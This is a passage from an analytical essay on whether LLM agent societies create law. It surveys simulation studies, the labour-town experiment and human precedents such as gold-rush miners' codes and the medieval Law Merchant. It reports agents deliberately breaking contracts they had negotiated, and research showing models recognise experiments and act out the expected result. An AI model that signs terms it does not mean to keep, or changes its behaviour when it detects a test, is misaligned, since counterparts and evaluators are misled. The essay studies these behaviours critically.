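| Robbery attempts | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
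| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Accepted trades | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Agents made more trade offers under the ruler than before, but the share they accepted fell slightly, from about a third to just under a third. Dai and colleagues nevertheless describe "flourishing mutual trade" in this period.

The prompts explain the early violence better than hunger does, since a day of farming on the opening land brings 5 units of food on average, five times what an agent eats. Agents read that they are self-centred, that glory matters more than self-preservation, and that successful robbery often brings more food and a higher social position.

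Some conditions delayed or prevented the move to a single ruler. When agents remembered only the previous day, instead of their usual last 30 events, they took more than 90 days on average to unite, and they didn't always succeed. A low value of Top-p, a setting that restricts a model to its more probable words, had a similar effect. At 0.5, the agents only robbed and resisted, and a ruler emerged late or never. The size of the group and the agents' assigned aggressiveness made little difference.

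These failures suggest how the ruler arises. According to its prompt, a robbed agent is right to concede only after it has lost many times to the same robber, but an agent that remembers only one day can't know that it has. The Top-p result suggests that the model's most probable answer was to fight, and that concessions came from its less probable answers. Because no agent could take back a concession, the number of independent agents could fall from nine but never rise. As long as independent agents occasionally conceded, the group had to end up with one ruler. The permanence of concessions probably explains more of the result than any desire for order among the agents.

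### Law or only power

By Hart's standards, the ruler has power but has made no law. It can't announce that robbery is forbidden or settle a quarrel. According to the agents' prompt, a superior will punish anyone who cheats in a trade, but the list of actions includes no punishment, so the only force a ruler can use is more robbery. The ruler also fails Hobbes's less demanding test, that law is the command of the sovereign, because it issues no commands.

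The automatic transfer of subordinates looks a little like the rule of succession that King Rex's subjects lacked, but it doesn't depend on the subordinates accepting it, because the program reassigns them and blocks any refusal. The ruler doesn't need to be strong either. Agents differed so little in strength that the strongest of nine would typically beat the weakest in only about 64% of fights.

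Part of the peace may also come from the program. An independent agent reads that it may rob superiors and other independent agents, but not subordinates. If a similar limit applied to everyone, agents would have almost no one left to rob once all but one were subordinates.

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of research on agents' behaviour, cites the experiment as evidence that LLM agents can "spontaneously establish institutions through dialogue and experience". This overstates the result, because the agents had no action for talking to one another and the institution was built into the option to concede. The agents decided only when to concede and to whom.

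### Rules that nobody has to follow

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) gave agents a procedure for making rules but no activity for those rules to govern. They took the idea from Nomic, a game in which players change the rules as they play. A group of agents reads one of four invented legal dilemmas about AI. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a rule, argues for it and votes for one proposal, possibly its own. The author of a winning proposal gets 10 points, and if the vote is undecided, each agent gets 5.

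The researchers compared groups of ten different open models with groups of five copies of one model. The table also shows what agents would do if they picked proposals at random.

| | Ten different models | Five copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for one's own proposal | 3% to 44%, depending on the model | Up to 87% |
| Votes returned to a supporter from the previous round | 16% | 45% |
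| The same, at random | about 10% | about 20% |
| Votes that changed between rounds | 72% | 43% |
| The same, at random | about 90% | about 80% |

Hota and Jokinen describe alliances, betrayals and tit-for-tat voting. Agents returned votes more often than chance would predict, but only slightly in the mixed groups. Some of the difference between the same-model and mixed groups is due to their size, because an agent choosing among five proposals will return a vote by chance twice as often as one choosing among ten. If the count of returned votes includes votes for oneself, agents in the same-model groups that kept voting for their own proposals would raise it further.

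The mixed groups agreed on a winner in 90 of 120 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 21 of the winning rules, Llama 2 wrote 16, and Gemma 3 and Llama 3 wrote one each. So language models can draft rules and usually settle on one when they can vote. But Rehm (2026) points out in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* that the rules never take effect. No agent can break them or be harmed by them, so an agent risks little by voting for one.

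*On the Democratic Society of LLM Agents* has a similar limit. Its agents faced a flood, discussed policies and voted on whether to build a dam, and the democratic process significantly affected their willingness to cooperate. But the designers supplied the voting, and the agents did not vote on rules for each other's conduct or on what would happen to those who broke them.

Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more freedom. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) covers 27,269 of them and concludes that they built the same social institutions as human societies within three to five days. Its main evidence is a count of topics, including 99,952 mentions of governance, an average of fewer than four per agent. Agents can post about governance without binding anyone to a rule.

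### Who pays for punishment

An agent that punishes has to give up something to do so, while everyone benefits if the punishment works. In a standard experiment that illustrates this problem, four agents each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group receives 1.6 tokens while the contributor loses a net 0.6. Each agent ends the round with 32 tokens if all contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes.

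Now suppose one agent keeps its tokens while the others contribute all of theirs. The pot holds 60 and pays 24 to each agent, so the free rider has 44. Each contributor can then pay 1 token to remove 3 of the free rider's. Removing 15 leaves the free rider worse off than if it had contributed. Suppose one contributor pays the 5 tokens to do this, and the free rider contributes in the next round.

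| | First round | After punishment | Second round | Total | Total with no punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider | 44 | 29 | 32 | 61 | 88 |
| Punisher | 24 | 19 | 32 | 51 | 48 |
| Each other contributor | 24 | 24 | 32 | 56 | 48 |

The punisher gains 3 tokens and the other two contributors gain 8 each. So all three want the free rider punished, but each would prefer that another do it. If they all wait, nobody punishes. Game theorists call an agent that contributes but leaves punishment to others a second-order free rider. The punisher's gain also depends on the free rider changing its behavior. The punisher would lose 5 tokens if it punished in the last round, or if it punished an agent like Anchor, which kept offending however much it lost.

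The group could share the cost by having each of the four pay 1.25 tokens into a fund for a hired punisher, but then somebody has to make them pay.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran this game for ten rounds with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older model family. In human groups, the option to punish raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among these agents, it lowered them at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

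The agents failed differently from the selfish players in the example. At three of the six model sizes, they tended to punish the agents who had contributed most. Only the largest model leaned towards punishing those who had contributed least. Revenge doesn't explain the punishment of high contributors, since being punished in one round was almost unrelated to punishing in the next. Such agents would have to learn whom to punish before it mattered who paid for the punishment. These models are small and dated, so the result is weak evidence of what current models would do.

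### Joining a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined either a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the group with sanctions could punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the recipient, and each token spent on reward gave the recipient 1. Members had a separate 20 tokens for sanctions but kept any they didn't spend, so punishing others still reduced their own earnings.

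The table shows five of the nine model settings, each with five runs from early 2025. A free rider here is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
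| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69% |

Agents that joined the group with sanctions didn't always cooperate more. The o3-mini agents always joined it but gave only about half their tokens, while the GPT-4o mini agents joined much less often and gave more.

The most cooperative agents strongly preferred rewards to punishment. The Llama agents gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. Punishment still lowered their earnings, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Given their contributions, the Llama agents should have earned about 51.2 tokens a round, but they earned 46.8. The missing 4.4 tokens imply roughly one token of punishment per agent per round. These groups had no free riders, so the punishment fell on agents who were contributing, though some may have given less than others.

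The Llama agents paid to punish, but it is doubtful that punishment kept them cooperative, since they may have been inclined to contribute anyway. Adding one or two agents that never contribute would be a better test, because the others would then have a free rider to punish and a reason to leave the punishing to someone else.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents fish from a shared stock that collapses if they take too much. Each round, they propose norms in their own words and vote on which to adopt. The agents themselves judge who has broken the norm, and any agent may punish another by giving up some of its own payoff.

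In tests with three LLMs, groups that voted on a norm survived 27.1 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn from more successful members survived 17.6, and groups with neither survived 16.2. An agreed norm clearly helped, but it is unknown whether punishment did, because the researchers removed it only from a version with simple rule-following programs, where cooperation then collapsed. In the LLM runs, the norm may have helped mainly because everyone then knew how much to catch.

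Other evidence suggests that coordination can help without punishment. In a similar fishery, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, had agents elect a leader whose policy would guide the group. Elected leadership raised total welfare by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6%, although every agent still chose its own catch. Only the leader saw how much each agent had taken, and it reported to the group. Being named in that report may have worked as a mild sanction. The designers had created the office and the elections, so the agents decided only who held the office and with what policy.

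### Enforcement that costs nothing

In the most successful designs, a program enforces whatever the agents agree, so no agent has to spend anything on punishment. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts of this kind. Without contracts or any other added mechanism, all six of its models defected on the other players. One of the games shows why contracts helped. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose they sign a contract under which the program transfers 2 from a player that defects to one that cooperates. A lone defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

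Without such a program, agreements are much weaker. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) examines agents that negotiate a contract and then decide whether to keep it. They often broke it, even when it was easy to fulfil. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' breaches and 55.6% of suppliers' breaches as deliberate. Agents can evidently write terms they don't intend to honour, so a signed contract is poor evidence of a rule unless somebody enforces it.

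In Rehm's own experiment, the closest of these to a working legislature, the agents write and approve the laws that bind them, unlike the workers in the firm's town. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish a round. After fishing, an agent may propose a law in the form of a short computer program. The system tests the program on a copy of the lake and the agents' accounts, and then the agents vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group.

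Rehm ran each of eight models five times per condition. When fish were plentiful, the group got through all 12 rounds without anybody starving in 21 of 40 runs without laws and 30 of 40 with them. A gap this large would be fairly unlikely by chance if it were the only comparison, but Rehm made six, and after correcting for this the result is only suggestive. When the lake couldn't feed all five agents, laws barely helped, with one run succeeding with them and none without.

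The agents proposed laws that could have saved some of these groups but voted most of them down. Catch limits made up 47% of all proposals and passed 35% of the time. Laws that would immediately remove a named agent made up 17% and passed 1.6% of the time. Most of these were meant to leave fewer agents to feed rather than to punish the agent named.

In a separate test with a fixed removal law, Rehm added a note that removal requires a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The proposal to remove another agent met none of these conditions, and support for it fell by 28 percentage points. A note that the removed agent would die lowered support by only 10 points. The agents seem to distinguish punishing a breach from getting rid of somebody, which is closer to law than anything in *Artificial Leviathan*. However, the idea of due process came from Rehm's note, so this is evidence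 that agents respond to a legal standard, but not that they would invent one.

Longer reasoning raised success in the scarce lake from 1 run in 40 to 11 in 40, whereas reasoning models had tended to cooperate less in the game with two groups. The difference may come from how rules were enforced. An agent that thinks carefully about its own interest has a reason to leave punishment to others when punishing reduces its own payoff, but not when a program enforces the rules. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this explanation is right.

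The table compares the main experiments by what was there at the start and who bore the cost of enforcement.

| Experiment | Rules at the start | Institutions at the start | What the agents added | Who pays to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | None | None, but a built-in way to submit | A hierarchy | Nobody, the program does it |
| Hota and Jokinen | None | A vote | Written rules | Nobody enforces |
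| Teo | None | None, but a power to punish | Punishment, often of contributors | The punisher |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | One group with sanctions, one without | Membership, rewards, some punishment | The punisher |
| Gupta and colleagues | No shared rule | A vote and a power to punish | A fishing norm | The punisher |
| Faulkner and colleagues | None | An elected leader | Fishing policies | Nobody enforces |
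| Tewolde and colleagues | None | Automatic contracts | Agreements | Nobody, the program does it |
| Rehm | None | A vote and automatic laws | Limits, penalties and transfers | Nobody, the program does it |

None of these agents created an office of judge or enforcer that the designers hadn't provided, and none of the designs gave them much opportunity to. Rehm's lake could be adapted to test whether agents would create one. An experimenter could stop the laws from running automatically, let agents punish others at their own expense, and see whether they vote to pay one agent from the existing common treasury to do it. The role would have become an office if the others accepted a replacement when that agent left.

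## Whether the law emerged or was supplied by the designers and the training data

Wang and colleagues describe the empty-code setting as a way to simulate "legal emergence". In the abstract of the July 2026 version, they write that the rules evolve "naturally" as agents deal with institutions. Whether this is right depends on how much of the law was already in the prompts or the model's memory.

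### The argument for emergence

The case for emergence goes like this:

1. The town began with no laws.
2. Nobody wrote the later laws in advance.
3. Disputes between the agents prompted the legislator to write them.
4. The laws then changed how the firm and the workers behaved.
5. So law emerged in the town.

There is a good case that the law emerged. The designers did not script the firm's decision to cut wages before safety spending, or any particular worker's decision to sue. The legislator learns about problems only from lawsuits, so the code depends on what the firm tries and what the workers object to. The order of events also fits this view, since the workers sued without success, turned to protest, and gave lawsuits a higher priority again once there were laws to sue under. Nobody could have worked out the wording of the code without simulating the town, which is all that Bedau's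 definition of weak emergence requires. The rules come from a recognised lawmaker and a court applies them, so by Hart's standards they are real rules of a legal system.

But suppose the designers had stored fifty real labour laws in a file, and a program released the closest match whenever a lawsuit failed. That town would also start with an empty legal code, disputes would prompt every law, and the laws could change behaviour. Few people would say that law had emerged there, because somebody had written it all beforehand. The argument therefore depends mostly on how different the legislator is from such a file.

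### What the town had at the start

The agents started with an empty legal code, but they had a court, a legislature and a means of enforcement from the first turn. They never had to agree on who could make laws, persuade a losing party to accept a ruling or find somebody to collect a fine. So only the rules could have emerged among the agents.

The prompts also supplied legal ideas that the code did not. They describe sabotage and unsafe working conditions as illegal, although no law forbade either at the start, so the firm began with the idea that unsafe work is illegal.

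### How much of each law was left to write

A minimum wage is a likely first law for this town. The table shows how much of it the prompts already contained.

| Part of the law | What the prompts supplied | What the legislator had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A list of facts for calculating payments, starting with the hourly wage | Whether to begin with wages, hours or safety |
| Threshold | The town's average wage of 30 | Whether to use that figure or another |
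| Compensation | The judge's definition: the gap between legal and actual pay | Very little |
| Fine | An example of a percentage, 50% | How large to make it |
| Period | Two options | Which one to choose |

The legislator's prompt also has two slots, labeled "Experimental Mandate" and "Deterrence as the Primary Principle", whose text Wang and colleagues don't print. If the second slot's text matches its label, the designers told the legislator to put deterrence first, and the town's fines may have risen partly because the model was following instructions.

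The design has another, more important gap. The judge is barred from using real-world legal knowledge, but the legislator is not, so law remembered from the training data can still enter through the statutes.

### Where the disputes came from

The claim that disputes prompted the laws is the best supported of the four premises. But the design makes it nearly certain, because a legislator that obeys its instructions can make law only in response to a dispute.

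The disputes may also depend on remembered law. The same model, given different prompts, plays the workers and the legislator. If it has learned from labour law that an employer shouldn't cut pay without agreement, the worker will sue over a pay cut, and the legislator will agree that the failed lawsuit reveals a problem. Their agreement would then not show that two parties had independently reached the same view of what is unfair.

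### Whether the laws changed behaviour

The higher welfare in the empty-code town is only suggestive evidence, since it could be due to chance or to the court itself. The shift back towards lawsuits is more persuasive because it happened within the same runs, after the same workers had tried an empty court.

A better comparison would be a town that has a court and a legislator but whose code stays empty for all four months. Any difference between that town and the ordinary empty-code town would have to come from the laws.

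The argument supports only a narrower conclusion. When a language model was given a court, a legislature and some strong hints, it responded to unscripted disputes by writing rules that no designer had written out for it. The model may have worked out these rules itself or reproduced them from its training data.

### Remembered laws

Language models are trained on labour codes, court reports, union pamphlets and many news stories about minimum wages. A law requiring the firm to pay at least 30 an hour would have the same text whether the legislator reasoned from the workers' complaints, copied the average from its prompt, or reproduced the sort of law that usually follows such complaints in its training data.

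Hota and Jokinen, who had models propose and vote on laws, warn in their review of earlier work that language models often reproduce patterns from their training data when they seem to be reasoning about law. Newer models reason much better than the ones Hota and Jokinen tested, but they still remember their training data, and a model that can recall minimum wage laws has little need to work one out from first principles.

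Another experiment by Wang and colleagues offers evidence on whether a model's behavior reflects laws that its prompt doesn't mention. Each agent read a description of itself and its society that left out the law on selling sex, then decided whether to accept money for sex. With the model Qwen2.5-72B, 4.6% of agents accepted in a developing country where selling sex is legal, and 0.07% in a developing country where it is illegal. The researchers conclude that models can absorb a country's legal environment.

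This is only partly convincing. Custom and religion also differ between the two countries. In a third, developed country where selling sex is also legal, 1.9% of agents accepted. Acceptance rose to 10.8% when the researchers told agents to expect no legal consequences, and was 1.6% when they told them to expect moderate punishment. Without either instruction, agents in that country behaved roughly as if selling sex were an offence. The models clearly encode expectations about what people do in different societies, but these don't always match the law.

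### Human founders borrow too

One reply is that people also base new laws on ones they already know, so if borrowing meant that a law had not emerged, hardly any human law would have emerged. New states copy constitutions, and settlers bring the law of their home country. Britain's first modern minimum wages, in 1909, followed a model that the Australian colony of Victoria had introduced in 1896, but they are still considered Britain's own law.

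The reply answers the objection that a remembered law isn't the town's own. A rule becomes law in a town because its legislature adopts it and its court applies it, wherever the wording came from. Picking a suitable rule and fitting it to local conditions also takes some judgement, and a legislator that did this well would have contributed something.

Human borrowing of laws doesn't support the claim that agents without law would invent it. A chain of borrowing, such as the one that includes Victoria's wages boards, eventually leads back to people who had nothing to copy, and no simulation with current language models includes agents in that position.

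The reply also fails if the simulation is supposed to explain why labour law arises. Suppose a researcher thinks that conflict between a powerful employer and weak workers tends to produce a minimum wage, and the simulated town then adopts one. This doesn't confirm the explanation, because the model learned from what people wrote about minimum wages in human societies. It might produce the same law even if the real cause in those societies were something else, such as an election or a churchmen's campaign against sweatshops.

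Recall of human law is much less of a problem for someone who wants to know how AI agents will behave. Any agents that companies deploy in the near future will know a great deal of human law, so a test without that knowledge would involve agents nobody uses. It still matters whether agents only reproduce familiar law, because a society of AI agents may have problems that no human legislature has dealt with.

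### Whether models recognise the experiment

A model may also recognise the experiment itself and act out the expected result. Psychologists know this problem from human volunteers, who sometimes do what they think the experimenter wants. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), revised in September 2026, examines how common it is in simulations with language models. The name stands for six requirements:

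- **Profile:** the agents differ from one another.
- **Interaction:** they respond to what others actually do, and not to figures supplied by the researcher.
- **Memory:** they retain what happened earlier.
- **Minimal control:** the prompts don't push them towards the result.
- **Unawareness:** they can't tell what the experiment is about.
- **Realism:** the researchers compare the result with data about real people.

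The researchers checked 576 simulations from 350 papers. Only 14 met all six requirements, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one.

To test unawareness, the researchers showed six recent models the instructions from each simulation and asked what it was about and how it would turn out. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases overall, and in 62.5% for simulations about the emergence of norms, institutions and culture. Older models scored 50.8% in a pilot with 39 papers. The researchers conclude that the problem gets worse as models improve, which is plausible, but the pilot used a different set of papers, which could explain some of the difference.

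The researchers also reproduced five published experiments, because an agent that can name an experiment when asked may not think about it while playing a part. One concerned balance theory, which predicts that people avoid certain patterns of friendship, such as being friends with two people who are enemies. In the original design, agents read who was friends with whom and often mentioned the theory in their reasoning, and 60.7% of groups of three ended up balanced. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, only 34.4% of groups were balanced. An agent with two friends who disliked each other would typically remark on the situation and keep both friendships. Conversation alone made almost no difference, but the figure fell when the researchers also gave the agents varied characters and hid the theory from them.

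This is good evidence that recognition can produce a result, but it doesn't always do so. In another of the five reproductions, about how social networks grow, the main pattern still appeared after the researchers removed the clues.

*The PIMMUR Principles* also reports that 50.6% of the prompts steered agents towards the result, but this figure is much less reliable because it rests on judgements by language models, which disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 judged 28% of the simulations to be free of steering, while Gemini 3.7 judged 73% to be. For simulations about norms and institutions, the figures were 15% and 70%. Agreement with human judges on a small sample was only moderate.

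The firm-and-workers town does reasonably well on some of these requirements. The workers have different characters, and they react to what the firm and their colleagues did. The agents' unawareness is more doubtful. The judge's prompt opens by calling it a judge in "a simulated society", and the Game Master is told it is analysing events for a social simulation. An agent can know this without knowing the hypothesis, but a legislator that reads about workers repeatedly losing lawsuits because no law protects them can probably guess what is supposed to happen next. Researchers could check by giving the published prompts to several models and asking them to predict the outcome.

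The audit's rule of thumb for steering is that an instruction goes too far if the simulation would still run without it but the reported result would probably disappear. The town would still run without the list of typical legal problems or the averages. Wang and colleagues don't report any runs without them, so we can't tell whether the laws would disappear.

According to the audit, its principles don't apply to studies of machine societies for their own sake. If AI agents write labour laws because they recognise a story about labour law, that is a fact about AI agents, and it becomes a fault only when someone uses the agents as evidence about people.

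### Agents that learned without language

One way to rule out recall is to use agents that were never trained on text. Before LLM agents became common, researchers studied norms in agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. These agents start by acting more or less at random, with no language and no concept of a rule.

Köster and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior in Artificial Agents*, put artificial agents in a simulated landscape where they gathered berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm came later, so the agents had trouble connecting the two. In some versions the poisonous berry was taboo. Eating it left a visible mark, and other agents earned a reward for punishing marked agents. Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when it was taboo, because the punishment came much sooner than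 the illness.

The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. Overall returns went up, even though the taboo deprived agents of good food and led to pointless punishment. The arbitrary rule gave agents more practice at punishing, so they became reliable enforcers earlier, which helped everyone learn to avoid the poison. Agents first learned to enforce the taboo, then learned to comply because others were enforcing it.

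In this experiment the designers chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded the agents that punished them. *A Learning Agent That Acquires Social Norms from Public Sanctions in Decentralized Multi-Agent Settings* (Vinitsky et al., 2023) did not specify the content of the norms. Its agents could see every punishment in the group and learned from them to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved. They also had a built-in motive to punish what the group disapproved of. In one of the games, berries grow faster when most of them are the same colour, so the group gains by settling on a colour even though its members prefer different ones. Norms emerged in these groups, and under some conditions they made the groups better off.

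The table compares these experiments with the empty-code town.

| | Prior knowledge of law | Who chose the rules | Why anyone punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-code town | Extensive | The legislator, with hints from its prompt | The designers instructed the judge to |
| Köster and colleagues | None | The designers | The designers rewarded it |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | None | The agents, through what they punished | The designers built in the motive |

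Designers still shaped the outcome when the agents had no training text, because an agent that starts with no knowledge needs a reason to punish, and in both experiments the researchers had to provide one. The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues come closest to making their own rules, but they had no court, no legislature and no way to state a rule or argue about it. At best they resemble the society Hart describes before it has law. Even that is debatable, since agents without language can punish one another but can't explain why the punishment was deserved.

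The agents in these experiments learned to enforce and obey rules from reward alone, which counts against the sceptical view that agents can learn to do so only by imitating human texts.

### Tests that would separate discovery from recall

*The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using language models trained only on historical texts. A model trained on nothing written after 1950 couldn't recognise experiments devised later. But 1950 is far too late for labour law, because minimum wages, overtime pay and the forty-hour week all existed by then. The cut-off would have to fall before the 1890s, and the training texts would still describe factory acts, trade unions and courts.

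It would be easier to change the town so that familiar law is the wrong solution. Suppose the machines release a toxic gas each time someone starts them but are harmless while running. A worker who does 40 hours in four ten-hour shifts breathes the gas four times a week. If workers fall ill and sue, a legislator relying on memory might limit shifts to eight hours. The same 40 hours would then take five shifts, and exposure would rise by a quarter. A legislator that examined the cases could instead limit how often the machines are started.

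Models can probably do this kind of reasoning, since they found most of the planted gaps in SocioHack's fictional worlds. If the legislator did write a law about start-ups, it would have worked out its content, but it would already have known what a law is.

A more neutral prompt could tell the legislator only that it can change the town's rules or leave them alone, without listing common problems or providing a form with spaces for a fine and compensation. If the legislator then wrote no laws, the original instructions were probably the main reason it had written them before. If it still wrote laws with fines and compensation, those features would have come from the model, though it might have been reproducing them from its training data.

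The averages are probably the easiest thing to change. The published settings include a switch named KNOW_ARRANGEMENT, which is on and may control whether agents see the town's usual terms of work. Removing the averages would not hide all wage information, since a worker who sues over a cut from 30 to 24 is likely to mention both numbers. Showing the legislator a false average in its prompt, such as 45 when the wage starts at 30, would be more informative than removing the average.

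| Minimum wage in the new law | Likely source |
|---|---|
| 45 | Copied from the prompt |
| 30 | Taken from the workers' lawsuits |
| A familiar figure, such as the US federal minimum of 7.25 | Remembered |
| A share of the firm's profit | Probably worked out, or remembered from a less common kind of law |

Researchers could also test how much the disputes contribute to the laws by giving the legislator lawsuits from a different run, or by letting it legislate without any. If it writes much the same laws each time, the town's disputes determined when the laws appeared but had little influence on their content.

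Finally, the town should run on models from several developers. Hota and Jokinen mixed ten models and found that some were more successful at persuading than others. If the models had been equally persuasive, differences that large would have come up by chance about three times in ten million. A legal code written by one model may therefore reflect that model's habits more than the town's problems. Using one model for the workers and another for the legislator would also show whether they still agree on what is unfair when their training differs.

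Agreement between models is harder to interpret than disagreement. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so if five models all write a minimum wage, the rule may come from labour codes in their shared training data. It would be much stronger evidence that the law emerged if they all limited machine start-ups in the town with the toxic gas, because neither the prompt nor any well-known labour law would have supplied that rule.

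## How law has arisen among people without a state

LLM agents learned what they know of law from people, who have sometimes made and enforced rules where no state would do it for them. The gold miners of California and the merchants of medieval Europe are two cases with good records of who made the rules, who judged and who punished. In both cases, scholars disagree about how well the arrangements worked or how independent they were of public authority.

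### Miners' meetings

A carpenter found gold at a California sawmill on 24 January 1848, nine days before the peace treaty that transferred the territory from Mexico to the United States. In February, the military governor abolished the Mexican laws on acquiring mining rights and put nothing in their place. In *The California Gold Rush*, Umbeck (1977) argues that nobody could have enforced such laws anyway. Soldiers earned $7 a month, and many deserted for the mines. Until 1866, the miners were legally trespassers on federal land.

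In 1848, there was so much gold land that miners moved upstream when a place got crowded. They made agreements about sharing work, but Umbeck found none that gave a man his own piece of ground. Some groups pooled food and tools and let each man keep the gold he dug. This soon failed because the others rushed to any rich spot a man found, and sometimes four or five dug inside a circle six feet across. Other groups washed their dirt together and split the gold evenly, except that the finder kept any nugget over half an ounce. Umbeck thinks they made this exception because nuggets were easy to hide, so a rule about sharing them would have been hard to enforce.

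California had about 107,000 people by the end of 1849, and good land became scarce. One miner described how, about a week after his camp began, two men quarreled because their diggings had come close together. A few days later, friends of one of them called a meeting, where the miners elected a chairman, set the boundaries of a mining district and allowed each miner a claim of a fixed size. Umbeck collected nearly 200 codes from meetings like this, out of an estimated 500 districts, and miners had decided every code by majority vote.

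The miners also judged disputes themselves. At Jackass Gulch, a jury of five decided them, and in the Kelsey district only miners could be jurors or arbitrators. Punishment was mostly up to the neighbours. As long as a miner worked his claim for the required number of days, the others would help him drive off anyone who tried to take it over, because each of them might need the same help.

Umbeck explains the timing by comparing the gain from rules with their cost. In an invented example, a man can earn 8 a day elsewhere. On a rich stretch of river, each miner finds 20 a day minus the number of miners there. With six miners, each finds 14, and together they earn 36 more than they could elsewhere. If nobody can keep newcomers out, more will come until twelve miners find 8 each and the gain is gone. On a poor stretch, where each finds 12 minus the number of miners, the largest possible gain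 is only 4. If meetings and guard duty cost 10 a day, the miners will make rules on the rich stretch but not on the poor one. Umbeck assumes that these costs also rise with the value of the land, but more slowly.

There is good evidence that the codes affected behaviour. Miners dug ditches that took months or years to pay for themselves, and some paid thousands of dollars for another man's claim. Congress offered federal titles in 1866, but miners had taken out only four by the following year, apparently because they thought a federal title added little.

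However, their claims may have been less secure than this suggests. *Order Without Law?* reports that the codes gave as much attention to the rights of claim-jumpers as to those of claim holders, which led to constant insecurity and litigation. Clay and Wright (2011), in *Gold Rush Legacy*, write that jumping became the most common way to get a claim. But under most codes an idle claim was open to anyone, so the rules often allowed jumping. This insecurity therefore counts against Umbeck's view that the camps created secure property, but much less against the view that they had law.

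By Hart's standards, the camps had a lot of law. The meeting could change the rules and the jury could settle disputes. In Kelsey, an official called the recorder had to keep a copy of the code posted in public, which is about as simple as a rule of recognition can be.

Force still mattered. In one district, newcomers without claims outnumbered the holders and voted to cut every claim to forty feet, and the holders had to accept it. Umbeck points out that if miners were about equally good with guns, the majority would also have won a fight. The state also became involved fairly early. From 1851, California's courts accepted the camps' customs as evidence in mining cases.

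### Merchants who could leave town

A merchant at a medieval fair might sell goods from a sample, deliver worse ones months later and never come back. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) examines how a judge with no power over distant merchants could have made them pay. In the paper's account, merchants developed their own code, the Law Merchant, under which a local official or another merchant judged disputes. Other merchants punished anyone who ignored a judgment by refusing to trade with them.

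If merchants could refuse to trade with a cheat, it isn't obvious why they needed a judge. Milgrom and colleagues answer that in a large community most traders don't know who has cheated. In their model, the judge keeps the records:

1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment. If so, they don't trade.
2. They trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
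3. A victim can complain, at some cost, but only if he paid the fee beforehand.
4. The judge decides the case correctly and sets the compensation.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. A refusal goes on the record.

Everyone in the model acts out of self-interest. Traders pay the fee so that they can complain if they are cheated, victims complain because they expect compensation, and cheats pay that compensation because they want to keep trading.

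This works only if future trade is worth enough. In one of the harder cases that Milgrom and colleagues consider, an honest trade earns 1 before a fee of one third, and cheating an honest partner earns 7. A complaint costs the victim 3, and half of whatever the cheat pays is lost in the transfer. Each trade is worth 90% as much to a trader as the one before it. Remaining in good standing is then worth

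(1 − 1/3) × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 6

A judgment that costs the cheat 6 cancels the extra profit from cheating, and the cheat is just willing to pay it. The victim receives 3, which just covers the cost of complaining. If trade were rarer and the 90% fell to 80%, good standing would be worth only 2.7. The cheat would refuse to pay 6, so victims would have no reason to complain.

The judge can be dishonest too, for example by threatening to report a false debt unless a trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can resist this if they expect that anyone who pays once will face new demands forever. But in the example above, that expectation is not quite enough to protect them. A trader who pays a tiny bribe, cheats the next partner and gives up trading makes about 6.7, while one who refuses loses a single trade and keeps future trade worth 6. If cheating earned 6 instead of 7,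 refusing would be better.

The historical evidence for the model is more doubtful than the model itself. A main example for Milgrom and colleagues was the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade around 1200. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012), conclude that public institutions enforced contracts there. According to Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs Lessons for Development* (2015), these included a dedicated public court, and there were no private judges. Even Milgrom and colleagues write that the fairs controlled who could enter and jailed cheats. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that merchants can do without public authority. But the model's main point, that a record of unpaid judgments makes a boycott possible, doesn't depend on who employs the judge.

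### Agreeing on what counts as a wrong

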